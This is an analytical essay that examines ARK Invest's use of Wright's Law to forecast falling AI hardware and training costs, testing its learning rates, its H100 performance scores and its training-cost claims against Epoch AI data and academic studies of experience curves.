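# ARK Invest's use of Wright's Law to forecast AI training and inference costs

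## Wright's Law and how ARK turns it into a yearly forecast

ARK Invest, a US fund manager led by Cathie Wood, publishes long-range forecasts of how quickly new technologies will become cheaper. It forecasts that the cost of training an AI model to a fixed level of performance will fall by about 70% a year, a figure it later raised to 75%, and that the cost of running a model will fall even faster. Training is the long computation that sets a model's internal numbers from data. Inference is the running of the finished model, which reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Both run mostly on AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs.

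Under Wright's Law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage with every doubling of cumulative production (all the units ever made). Fortune (2023) reported that much of the research in *Big Ideas*, ARK's annual outlook, depends on this rule. ARK has applied it to industrial robots, lithium-ion batteries and electric vehicles, and since 2022 to AI chips.

ARK also sells funds that hold shares in the companies it writes about. In its 2022 article on AI chips, ARK Invest forecast $1.7 trillion of revenue from AI hardware by 2030 and named Tesla's Dojo supercomputer as a contender in the Nvidia-led market. That December, *What Wright's Law of Production Means for AI in ARKQ* (Peters-Golden, 2022) used the same forecast to suggest that investors consider one of ARK's funds, which charged 0.75% a year and had Tesla as its largest holding. ARK's financial interest doesn't make its arithmetic wrong,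 but it is a reason to compare its figures with another source. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the computing power, cost and performance of AI models, has measured several of the same trends.

### The rule and its origin in aircraft

In symbols, Wright's Law is

C(x) = C(1) · x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, C(1) is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever x was to begin with. The learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, for instance, the learning rate is 20%. With both axes on a logarithmic scale the curve becomes a straight line, which makes it easy to draw and tempting to extend. Time appears nowhere in the formula.

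Theodore Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published what is now called Wright's Law in 1936 in "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". His central finding was that the average labour cost per aircraft fell by a constant proportion each time the quantity produced doubled. He had begun his studies in 1922, according to Colasuonno's *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (1967). His data were thin by later standards, covering fewer than 150 aircraft in one case and fewer than 40 in the other (Mishina, *Learning by New Experiences*).

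ARK quotes Wright's result as a 15% fall in cost per doubling. The usual figure is 20%, which Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) give in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, citing Wright's paper as a source. Billon (1960) uses the same "eighty per cent" curve to illustrate the technique in *Industrial Time Reduction Curves as Tools for Forecasting*. Henderson, however, puts the typical fall in labour at 10 to 15% in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, with wartime aircraft as the example. The figures may differ partly because the writers count different things. Wright also covered materials and overheads, and Colasuonno reports that Wright's curve for total cost changed slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th aircraft, so no single percentage describes it. ARK does not specify whether its 15% refers to labour or to the whole aircraft. After ten doublings,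 cost would be 20% of its starting level at ARK's rate and 11% at the usual one. This difference does not affect the AI forecast, for which ARK estimated a separate learning rate from chip data.

Two details of Wright's original formulation matter for chips. First, Colasuonno notes that Wright assumed no major design changes during production, whereas Nvidia replaces its chip designs every couple of years. ARK gets around this by counting units of computing performance instead of chips. Second, the law describes the cumulative average cost, which is the mean cost of every unit produced so far. ARK Invest's *What is Wright's Law?* defines it this way, and *Cumulative Average Formulation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), associates the same version with Wright. Buyers, however, care about the cost of the latest unit. If the average follows x^(−b), the cost of the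 latest unit soon follows the same slope at a lower level, roughly (1 − b) times the average. The same learning rate therefore applies to both costs, but the dollar figures differ.

Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, observes that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. Wright's explanations for falling costs included more practised workers, but also better tooling and set-up time spread over more units. Mishina points out that these explanations closely match Adam Smith's account of the pin factory, which is about the scale of production rather than experience.

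### From doublings to years

Moore's Law, the familiar alternative to Wright's Law, forecasts progress from the passage of time. It is usually quoted as a prediction that the number of transistors on a chip will double every 18 months to two years. Economists use the name more loosely for any case in which a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage a year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found that many technologies fit this pattern, each at its own rate.

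In 2019, ARK Invest published *Moore's Law Isn't Dead: It's Wrong. Long Live Wright's Law*, an article by its director of research, Brett Winton. It argues that Moore's Law implicitly assumes ever-growing demand. Computing became cheaper on schedule as long as transistor purchases grew rapidly. When growth in transistor production slowed, prices fell more slowly too. Wright's Law predicts this slowdown, which a law based on time alone cannot explain. Winton extends the argument to electric vehicles and genome sequencing in a podcast episode, *Wright's Law*.

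It is a reasonable argument, and it carries a cost that is easy to overlook. Investors want to know what something will cost in 2030, not after six more doublings. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs d, the number of cumulative doublings per year:

annual decline = 1 − (1 − learning rate)^d

Suppose a product has a learning rate of 20% and a price of $10,000. If cumulative production doubles every year (d = 1), the price falls 20% a year and reaches about $1,070 in ten years. If cumulative production instead quadruples every year (d = 2), the price falls 36% a year and reaches about $115 in ten years. The learning rate is the same in both cases, so the ninefold difference in the final price comes entirely from the production forecast.

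Production also has to keep growing. Suppose a factory has made ten years' worth of its current output and then holds output steady. Cumulative production rises 10% over the next year, which is about a seventh of a doubling, so at a 20% learning rate the price falls only 3%.

ARK's chip estimate also depends on how fast cumulative production grows. ARK equates a learning rate of 37.5% with a cost decline of 48% a year since 2014, which requires cumulative production to have doubled about 1.4 times a year, or grown 2.6-fold annually. Any forecast for 2030 also needs a growth rate for the years after 2022, whether or not the forecaster publishes it. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launch costs, states its growth assumption. Its central forecast, a fall from roughly $3,800 per kilogram to $300 by 2040, assumes that payload to orbit grows 13.3% a year, and the study also gives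 forecasts for slower and faster growth.

### Why a good fit proves little

ARK says that its chip data "corroborated Wright's Law". The trouble is that a close fit is what one would expect to see even if production had no effect on cost. Suppose cost falls at a steady rate m for some outside reason, such as university research, while cumulative production happens to grow at a steady rate g:

C(t) = C(0) · e^(−mt)

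x(t) = x(0) · e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

C = C(0) · (x / x(0))^(−m/g)

This is Wright's Law with b equal to m/g, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cost falls 20% a year for reasons unrelated to production and cumulative production doubles every year, the fitted learning rate will be 20%. If cumulative production quadruples every year, it will be 10.6%. Both fits will be perfect, but neither can be used to predict how cost would change if a company built more factories.

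Causation can also run from price to production, because lower prices attract more buyers and so increase production. A regression of cost on production then picks up this demand response along with any learning.

More data of the same kind does little to tell the two laws apart. Cumulative production is a running sum, so booms and slumps in yearly output largely average out, and its logarithm plotted against time is roughly a straight line. A better test needs products whose output fluctuated sharply or collapsed. Few such products appear in the data, partly because people seldom collect long cost records for things that nobody buys any more.

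### Tests on past technologies

The broadest comparison is *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which uses yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, over spans of 10 to 39 years. It tests six candidate laws by hindcasting, which means fitting each law to data up to a past year, forecasting the later years, and measuring the error. Wright's Law performed best, with Moore's Law close behind. The difference between the two in how fast errors grew with the forecasting horizon was borderline statistically significant. A law based only on each year's output did worse at short horizons, which suggests that cumulative production contains some information that annual output does not. A law combining Wright's and Moore's fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it.

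Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Nagy and colleagues also confirmed Sahal's point in the data, where production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case and the fitted b closely matched m/g. They say their database lacks the examples needed to separate the two laws.

Lafond and colleagues then asked how large the errors should be. They used 51 technologies, fitted the law to windows of six years, and forecast up to 20 years ahead. With steady production growth, the variance of the error in the logarithm of cost is approximately

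σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m here is the number of yearly changes in the data, and σ is the typical size of the yearly movements in cost that the law leaves unexplained. The first term in the bracket is bad luck still to come. The second is uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the square of the horizon.

ARK's chip forecast uses eight years of history to project eight years ahead, so the bracket equals 16 and the standard error is 4σ. For transistors, Lafond and colleagues estimate σ at 0.226. If AI chip costs are about as erratic, the actual cost could easily be 2.5 times higher or lower than the forecast, and a 95% band would extend to a factor of about six in each direction. Adjusting for autocorrelation would widen the band further. The band also assumes that future production is known, which was true in the hindcasts but is never true in a real forecast.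 Even with that information, Wright's Law only slightly outperformed Moore's Law. For solar panels, the two gave nearly the same central forecast.

*Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) studies US military production in the Second World War, when battlefield needs made demand and output rise steeply and then fall. This variation helps separate the effect of experience from that of time. The data include 152 monthly series on labour productivity in ships, aircraft and vehicles, and changes in unit cost for more than 500 products. For example, output of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and had dropped dramatically by the following spring, yet the hours of labour per vehicle kept falling, roughly in line with cumulative production. Across all the data, experience and a time trend unrelated to experience each accounted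 for about half of the decline in cost. The published version (2022) reaches the same conclusion.

Not every product behaved like the M-20. Mishina fits a learning rate of 27.9%, with a high correlation, to the labour hours for B-17 bombers built at Boeing's Seattle plant. But the hours per airframe fell to 15,316 by August 1944 and then rose to 21,357 by December as Boeing wound the programme down, whereas Wright's Law predicts that they only fall as cumulative production grows. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that Mishina rejected cumulative production as the cause of the savings, and that this finding does not generalise to their own data.

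The even split may well not hold for AI chips, which are very different from armoured cars, but if it did, it would change the forecasts considerably. Suppose a cost has been falling 20% a year while cumulative production doubled annually. If production growth sped up to two doublings a year, Wright's Law would predict a fall of 36% a year and the even split about 28%. If production nearly stopped, Wright's Law would predict almost no further decline, while the even split would still predict about 11% a year. While growth stays on its old path, all the versions give the same forecast, and Wright's Law is a serviceable way to extend a trend. It is least dependable for predicting how a surge or slump in production would affect cost, which is the case for which Winton prefers it.

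A forecaster also can't rely on another product's learning rate. Lafond and colleagues' estimates imply rates of about 5% per doubling for wind turbines, 23% for solar panels, 38% for DRAM memory chips and 44% for transistors. Billon studied records of 54 products from three manufacturers and found that slopes differed too much, even between successive models of one product type, to safely predict a new model's slope from an old one. He could usually estimate the slope well once a few lots had been produced. A forecast for AI chips therefore needs to use the chips' own record of cost and output.

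## The hardware curve: cost per unit of AI computing

ARK's data on AI chips come from *Applying Wright's Law To AI Accelerators* (2022) by Frank Downing, its research director for AI and cloud computing. Downing compared five Nvidia data-centre chips released at two-year intervals, from the K80 in 2014 to the H100 in 2022. He rated each chip in relative compute units (RCUs), where one RCU is the performance of one K80. A chip rated at 12 RCUs counts as twelve units of production.

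Nvidia's official prices aren't public, so Downing estimated them. He then added power, cooling and other overheads over a three-year life to get a total cost of ownership (TCO), and divided that by the RCU score. The table also lists each chip's peak speed in teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) and how many bits each number uses at that speed.

| Chip | Year | RCUs | Peak teraflops | Estimated price | TCO | TCO per RCU |
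|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2014 | 1 | 8.7 (32-bit) | $5,000 | $11,408 | $11,408 |
| P100 | 2016 | 3 | 18.7 (16-bit) | $10,500 | $15,840 | $5,280 |
| V100 | 2018 | 12 | 125 (16-bit) | $12,000 | $18,408 | $1,601 |
| A100 | 2020 | 38 | 312 (16-bit) | $15,000 | $23,544 | $620 |
| H100 | 2022 | 587 | 2,000 (8-bit) | $19,500 | $34,452 | $59 |

An H100 cost about four times as much as a K80 and, on this scale, did 587 times the work. The cost per RCU therefore fell from $11,408 to $59, or 48% a year. Leaving out running costs, which come to about $21 per watt of each chip's rated power, changes the annual decline only to 47%.

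Downing converted the yearly rate into a learning rate by estimating how many RCUs Nvidia had produced, using industry estimates, product documents and the company's financial statements. This gave ARK's figure of a 37.5% cost decline for each doubling of cumulative production. At that rate, the decline between 2014 and 2022 corresponds to about eleven doublings.

He then extended the curve to 2030 and arrived at five cents per RCU. To fall from $59 to five cents in eight years, the cost must drop 59% a year, faster than the 48% in his own data. At 48% a year, an RCU would cost about 31 cents in 2030. Since the learning rate stays at 37.5%, the faster decline requires cumulative production to grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. Over the eight years, the total amount of AI computing ever produced would grow 34,000-fold, compared with roughly 2,400-fold in the eight years before.

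### How much rests on the H100

Without the H100, the average yearly decline is 38%. Between the A100 and the H100, the yearly decline is 69%, so including the H100, the newest of the five chips, raises the average by ten percentage points.

The H100's score is hard to account for. Up to 2020 the RCU follows peak teraflops closely, and the A100 has 36 times the K80's teraflops and a score of 38. The H100 has 230 times the K80's teraflops but a score of 587, so it has about 6 times the A100's teraflops and about 15 times its score. Among the other improvements Downing describes, memory bandwidth roughly doubled and the links between chips became only 50% faster. He also mentions a speed-up of "up to 9x" from the H100's new arithmetic units, still well short of 15. He gives no formula for combining these gains into a score.

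The cost per unit of computing would have fallen about 45% a year since 2014 if the gain over the A100 were ninefold, or 42% a year if the gain were in line with peak teraflops.

Part of the rise in teraflops comes from using numbers with fewer bits. Neural networks tolerate rounding well, so chip designers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit. Each time the length halves, a chip can usually do twice as many operations. At 16 bits, the H100 is only about 3.2 times as fast as the A100. Using that 16-bit speed brings the yearly decline in cost per unit of computing to 37%, in line with the four older chips.

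Buyers benefit from shorter numbers if their models train equally well with them, so ARK is entitled to count the gain. But the gain is hard to extrapolate, because a designer can halve eight bits only three more times. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, warn that mixing formats nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Holding the format at 16 bits where the hardware allowed it, they found that performance per dollar rose 40.8% a year between 2007 and 2025, so cost fell about 29% a year. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) counts the change of format separately. It gives an underlying improvement of roughly 30% a year in price-performance (the computing performance that one dollar buys), plus a further factor of 10 to 100 from shorter numbers and tensor cores,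 which are circuits dedicated to the matrix arithmetic of neural networks.

Downing's own table gives a similar result after adjusting for number format. If an 8-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 32-bit one, his prices imply that the cost of computing fell about 30% a year from 2014 to 2022. He gives the same rate for Moore's Law, which he presents as much slower than progress in AI hardware. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used the prices of complete systems with the same chips. It estimated improvement at 27% a year and found that the pace slowed from the V100 to the A100 to the H100.

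Downing's estimate of $19,500 for the H100 proved low, but the chip's price matters less than its score. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H100 GPU sells like hot cakes with high profit margins* (2023) reported sales at $25,000 to $30,000. *GPU Shortage Intensifies* gives an original retail price of around $33,000 and second-hand prices of $40,000 to $51,000. At $30,000, the cost per RCU would be $77 instead of $59. Even at $40,000, the cost per RCU would have fallen by an average of about 45% a year since 2014.

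Wright's Law originally described the cost of making something, but ARK measures what buyers pay. The Decoder quotes an estimate by the investment bank Raymond James that an H100 cost Nvidia $3,320 to make. With a margin that wide, the price depends heavily on demand and on how many rivals Nvidia has. A new competitor could drive prices down sharply even if chips were no cheaper to make, and a shortage could keep prices high even as production costs fell.

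### Why counting performance tightens the fit

ARK counts performance instead of chips, which accounts for Nvidia's design changes but puts the RCU on both axes of its chart. When Nvidia releases a better chip, each one sold adds more RCUs to cumulative production, and the same improvement lowers the cost per RCU. A good fit therefore comes partly from the choice of unit. Separately, any two steady trends will fit Wright's Law.

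Suppose a company sells a million chips in every generation at $10,000 each, and outside research makes each generation four times as fast as the last. If one unit is the computing power of a first-generation chip, cumulative production over four generations is 1, 5, 21 and 85 million units, and the cost per unit is $10,000, $2,500, $625 and $156. On logarithmic axes, the points after the first generation lie almost on a straight line, with a learning rate close to 50%, even though the entire decline came from outside research and none of it from production experience.

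Measurement errors are also hard to see on such a chart. If ARK's score for the H100 is twice what it should be, correcting it would double the chip's cost per RCU and halve its contribution to production. The point would move up and to the left, roughly along the existing line, so an inflated score makes the curve longer without making it look less regular.

Sahal's result for steady trends makes the overlap explicit. RCU output grows with both spending and RCUs per dollar, so

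b = p / (p + s)

where p is the continuous growth rate of performance per dollar and s that of spending. ARK's figures of 37.5% per doubling and 48% a year fit together if spending grew about 37% a year.

### How spending feeds back into cost

Cheaper computing also means that a given budget buys more of it, which raises production and, under Wright's Law, lowers the cost again. Downing does not publish a calculation of this loop, but his learning rate is enough to do one. Let spending be multiplied by S each year and unit cost by c. Output is then multiplied by S/c. If cumulative production grows at the same steady rate as output, Wright's Law requires

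c = (S/c)^(−b), and therefore c = S^(−b/(1−b))

At a 37.5% learning rate, b is about 0.68 and the exponent is about −2.1, so each 1% of extra spending lowers cost by about 2%. The next table shows the yearly fall in cost at three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Spending grows 23% a year | 30% a year | 43% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 15% | 18% | 24% |
| 37.5% | 35% | 42% | 53% |
| 45% | 73% | 81% | 89% |

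The right-hand column matters because ARK later forecast a combined cost decline of 75% a year, with hardware costs falling 53% a year. At Downing's learning rate, that hardware decline requires spending to grow about 43% a year, while the five-cent forecast requires about 52%.

ARK's spending forecast is lower than either. In ARK Invest's *AI Infrastructure*, a talk on its 2026 outlook, Downing put spending on data-centre systems (servers, networking and storage, but not buildings or power supply) at nearly $500 billion in 2025 and forecast $1.4 trillion by 2030. *ARK Big Ideas 2026* (Downing and Soja, 2026) labels this path as growth of 30% a year, but its chart starts in 2023. From 2025 to 2030, spending grows only 23% a year, which implies that costs fall 35% a year at a 37.5% learning rate. A decline of 53% a year would require spending of about $3 trillion in 2030.

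Spending on AI chips could grow faster than total spending on data-centre systems as AI's share of that total rises. Gartner, a technology research firm, forecast in November 2026 that spending on AI-optimised servers would rise from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027. But the 2026 figure already equals about 60% of Gartner's total for data-centre systems, so a rising share cannot add to growth for long.

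Total spending has also run well ahead of ARK's forecast. Gartner (2026) puts it at $506 billion in 2025, and Gibson (2026), in *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027*, reports Gartner's October forecasts of $879 billion for 2026 and $1,366 billion for 2027. On those forecasts, spending would reach ARK's 2030 level about three years early. Gibson also reports that data-centre demand has more than doubled memory prices within twelve months, and Gartner expects the pressure to last through 2027, although computing should now be getting cheaper exceptionally fast if the loop worked as the formula describes. Some of the extra money is buying more expensive parts. The formula doesn't account for shortages because it assumes that factories can always turn a larger budget into more chips.

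It is also very sensitive to the learning rate. With spending growing 30% a year, raising the rate from 37.5% to 45% nearly doubles the yearly decline, from 42% to 81%. Above 50% the formula breaks down altogether. There b exceeds 1, so a doubling of cumulative production more than halves the cost, and a constant budget buys more than twice as much output per year after each doubling. Each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and production becomes infinite at a definite date:

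years remaining = (cumulative production / current yearly output) / (b − 1)

At a learning rate of 60%, b is about 1.32. At that rate, an industry whose past production equals two years of current output would reach infinite production in about six years, even if its annual spending stayed constant. A fitted rate above 50% can describe a past period in which spending shrank while chips improved, but it cannot hold for long in the future.

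### What has happened since 2023

For the years after ARK's table ends, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. The cost of a unit of computing has therefore fallen about 33% a year. The 90% confidence interval for the performance gain, 36 to 66%, corresponds to annual cost declines of 26 to 40%, so ARK's 48% decline is outside the range.

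The two figures measure different things. Epoch AI combines sales and prices for 24 chips from several makers and averages over everything sold in a quarter, so a new chip affects the average only as customers buy it. ARK's figure uses one new Nvidia chip every two years. Epoch uses purchase prices in constant 2025 dollars and leaves out running costs. Without the inflation adjustment, its growth rate is 45% and the cost decline about 31%. For Google's and Amazon's in-house chips, Epoch uses what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes the chips look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer.

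The most important difference is that Epoch multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so doubling the speed by halving the bits doesn't count as an improvement. This adjustment lowers the rate in Downing's table to about 30% a year. Most of the gap between ARK and Epoch therefore comes from the different measure of performance, and little of it from the different years. Epoch's comparison of two individual chips supports this. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which again works out to 49% a year.

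Chips bought in 2025 delivered about 2.35 times as much performance per dollar as those bought in 2023. Over the same two years, ARK's historical rate of 48% would have given a factor of 3.7, and the path to five cents a factor of 5.9. Part of the shortfall again depends on the number format, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, can work with 4-bit numbers. If each 4-bit operation counted as much as an 8-bit one, the gain would be nearly fourfold, enough to match ARK's historical rate but not the path to five cents. That gain would apply only to work that runs well in 4-bit arithmetic.

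The timing of the cost declines fits Wright's Law poorly. From early 2023 to mid-2024, as companies rushed to buy H100s, the computing sold per quarter rose more than sevenfold, by Epoch's figures, while its average cost fell only about 6%. Price-performance then roughly doubled over a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, even though sales of computing were growing more slowly by then. Under Wright's Law, cost should have fallen fastest during the first surge. The arrival of a new chip design explains the pattern better. Cumulative production may have helped pay for that design, but the formula doesn't account for the delay in any such effect.

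Epoch does not publish a learning rate, but its data allow a rough estimate. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If cumulative computing power also grows 2.5-fold a year, it doubles 1.3 times a year, and a yearly cost decline of 33% implies a learning rate of about 26%. This assumption favors ARK, because after the surge of 2023 the cumulative total was still growing faster than quarterly sales. The sum of Epoch's quarterly figures rose about 3.5-fold during 2025, which would lower the learning rate to about 20%. Those figures omit chips sold before 2023, so the true growth was somewhat slower and the learning rate somewhat higher.

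If spending matches ARK's forecast, the cost of computing would fall by about 15% a year up to 2030 at a learning rate of 26%, and by 35% a year at Downing's rate. Three years of data are too few to show which rate is more accurate. Calculated for single years, the same figures give a learning rate of roughly 10% for 2024, because buyers were still waiting for Blackwell, and 30% for 2025, once they had it.

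## Training cost: adding software gains to cheaper chips

Cheaper chips are only one part of ARK's training forecast. The cost of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it needs times the price of each operation, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. This second trend is algorithmic progress. If the price per operation falls by a fraction h in a year and the number of operations needed falls by a fraction s, then

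annual decline = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − s)

The result is the yearly fall in fixed-capability training cost, the cost of training a model to the same level of performance at each date. The newest models keep getting more expensive to train because companies aim for higher performance.

### ARK's claims since 2020

ARK has published four different rates in six years.

| Date | Yearly decline | ARK's wording | Evidence or breakdown |
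|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 90% | Tenfold a year | An image-recognition contest, 2017 to 2019 |
| 2022 | 60% | Halving every nine months to 2030 | Half hardware, half software |
| 2023 | 70% | 70% a year to 2030 | Two cost figures for GPT-3-level training |
| January 2024 | 75% | 75% a year to 2030 | Hardware 53%, software 47% |
| January 2025 | 75% | Halving every six months | About half hardware, half software |
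| May 2026 | 75% | "Down 75 percent", no period given | 54% per cumulative doubling |

In ARK Invest's *The Cost of AI Training is Improving* (2020), analyst James Wang reported that training ResNet-50, a network that classifies images, cost about $1,000 on a public cloud in 2017 and about $10 in 2019. He expected the cost to fall to $1 by the end of 2020. His data came from DAWNBench, a Stanford contest to train networks quickly and cheaply. Wang attributed a 16-fold gain in performance to better chips and systems, and an eightfold gain to better software and training methods. Amazon had not cut the rental price of Nvidia's V100 since 2017, so training on that chip became cheaper only because it took less time.

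Early results from a contest probably exaggerate the long-run rate, because the first entries leave plenty of waste for later ones to remove and every team tunes its software for one small task. Wang thought decades of slower growth might follow. He appears to have calculated his headline figure, 50 times the speed of Moore's Law, by dividing the hundredfold fall over two years by the doubling that Moore's Law would give. Measured in doublings per year, the ratio is 6.6. Elsewhere in the article, he describes the same tenfold yearly rate, in the computing used for training, as five times the rate of Moore's Law.

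The nine-month halving dates from a thread announcing *Big Ideas 2022*, in which ARK Invest (2022) forecast that rate through 2030 and expected about half of the decline to come from hardware and half from software and model design. *ARK Invest's Big Ideas 2022*, a summary of the outlook, gives the same rate as a fall of 60% a year. It also repeats ARK's example of a network the size of the human brain, which would have cost $2.5 billion to train in 2021 and would cost $600,000 in 2030, after twelve halvings in nine years.

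ARK then raised the annual rate of decline twice. With the increase from 60% to 75%, a $1 million training run would cost about $15 after eight years instead of $650.

### The two figures behind 70%

ARK Invest gives the basis for the 70% rate in the notes to an episode of its *FYI* podcast. The cost of training a model to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, or 69% a year. ARK expected the cost to keep falling by 70% a year through 2030, when the same training would cost about $30.

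The $4.6 million matches an estimate from Lambda, a company that rents out chips. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li calculated the cost from Lambda's rental price, not from OpenAI's actual bill. GPT-3 required 3.14 × 10²³ operations, and Li assumed that a V100 performs 28 trillion a second. One chip would then need 355 years, which comes to $4.6 million at $1.50 an hour.

The $450,000 probably comes from MosaicML, which sold a platform for training models. In September 2022, Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs*, advertised "GPT-3 quality" for about that sum. They had measured how fast their system trained and worked out the price of a complete run, but the model itself was still in training. By quality they meant predicted loss, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They took the prediction from a formula in the "Chinchilla" paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, which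 has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants fitted to earlier training runs. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 2.078. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 610 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 2.071 and needs 65% less computation.

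ARK's cost comparison is reasonably fair because both figures are a cloud company's price for one successful run and leave out staff, data and failed experiments. The match in performance is less certain because it was only theoretical. Venigalla and Li support it by pointing to AlexaLM-20B, which used a similar recipe and outperformed GPT-3.

The fall in cost can also be split between software and hardware. The new recipe needed 2.9 times fewer operations, a fall of 41% a year over two years, and each operation cost 3.6 times less, a fall of 47% a year. The hardware figure depends heavily on Li's assumption that a V100 runs at 28 trillion operations a second. Li says in a footnote that shorter number formats can make some language models train up to four times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic would, or 56 trillion operations a second on a V100. At that speed GPT-3 would have cost $2.3 million,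 and training cost would have fallen by 56% a year to 2022. If the V100 ran below 28 trillion, the decline would be faster than ARK's figures imply. ARK has only two data points, so its evidence can't show which speed is right.

Extending the software part to 2030 is harder to justify. GPT-3 had fewer than two training tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla paper recommends about 20. Moving from the first ratio to the second saves a lot of computation, but a developer can do it only once. For the cost to keep falling at the same rate, researchers would have to make a discovery of similar size every two years.

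### How 53% and 47% make 75%

ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* replaced the two-point estimate with separate forecasts for hardware and software. Each year, hardware would become 53% cheaper, and better algorithms would lower training costs by a further 47%. Training would then cost 0.47 × 0.53 ≈ 0.25 times as much as the year before, a 75% annual decline.

ARK's text applies Wright's Law only to hardware, but an accompanying chart plots the computation needed to train a network against cumulative RCUs produced, with a line of estimates alongside the actual values. ARK therefore treats software as if it also followed a production curve, but gives no learning rate for it. If the hardware forecast uses Downing's 37.5% learning rate, cumulative production doubles about 1.6 times a year, and the computation needed for training falls by about 33% per doubling.

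Making more chips could plausibly improve algorithms by letting researchers run more experiments, though the link isn't obvious. The chart can't confirm that this happens, because Sahal's point about steady trends also applies to software.

ARK names Chinchilla scaling and FlashAttention-2 among the software gains. It lists Chinchilla scaling as one of the improvements that would raise training performance more than fivefold between 2023 and 2024, but the $450,000 figure for 2022 already included it. Unless ARK meant developers who had not yet adopted the method, it counted the same gain twice.

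FlashAttention-2 speeds up attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others, mainly by moving less data in and out of the chip's memory. ARK credits it with a 2.8-fold speed-up in training GPT models. This gain comes from using the chip better, with little change in the number of operations the model needs, so it is limited by the chip's peak speed. Venigalla and Li regularly reached more than 40% of their chips' peak speed in 2022, which leaves room for at most a 2.5-fold improvement. They had also tried the first version of FlashAttention in their model, so the $450,000 may already reflect part of the speed-up.

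ARK's figures for 2030 are slightly inconsistent. Its table of expectations for that year shows training costs falling more than 40,000-fold, but seven years of 75% annual declines would reduce them only 16,000-fold. A 40,000-fold reduction over seven years would require annual declines of 78%.

A year later, Downing repeated the 75% figure in an ARK newsletter, *Starlink Is Riding Down Wright's Law's Cost Curve, & More* (Korus, 2025), and again attributed about half of it to hardware. His hardware example is the extra memory in Nvidia's H200 chip, which he says doubled peak performance in inference. This is weak evidence about training. He also points out that a company can apply software improvements to every chip it already owns but must buy new chips to get hardware improvements. On ARK's figures, a company that buys no new chips would therefore see its training costs fall by 47% a year.

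### Other measurements of algorithmic progress

The usual academic estimate of the software trend comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results on two standard text-prediction tests, from models published between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a formula in which loss depends on model size, data and publication date. The date term captures the gains from newer methods at a given model size. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

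A halving every eight months is a fall of 65% a year. Epoch AI's chip data imply that the cost of computing falls 33% a year. Together, the two declines come to 76% a year, almost exactly ARK's total. The combined figure ranges from 63% to 87% across the interval for the software estimate alone.

The two totals agree, but they split the decline differently between hardware and software. On a logarithmic scale, where successive declines add up, hardware accounts for 54% of ARK's total but only 28% of the other total. On the second split, Wright's Law, as Downing applied it to chips, would explain about a quarter of the fall in training cost, and research would explain the rest. The match is also partly luck, because the savings from shorter number formats, which ARK counts under hardware, appear in neither Epoch's chip measure nor the estimate by Ho and colleagues.

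These averages also hide how much the gains depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) started with an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They switched innovations on and off in small training runs and added other improvements from the literature, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Larger runs explained much of the gap, because the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grows with the amount of computation. Small runs therefore benefit far less from it.

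This matters for ARK's forecast because a fixed target needs less computation every year. At ARK's software rate, GPT-3-level training in 2030 would need about 1/160 of the computation MosaicML's recipe used in 2022, and gains that appear only in large runs might no longer apply. A hundredfold gain over eleven years means that the computation needed falls by 34% a year. Combined with Epoch's chip trend, that rate would lower the total annual cost decline to 56%.

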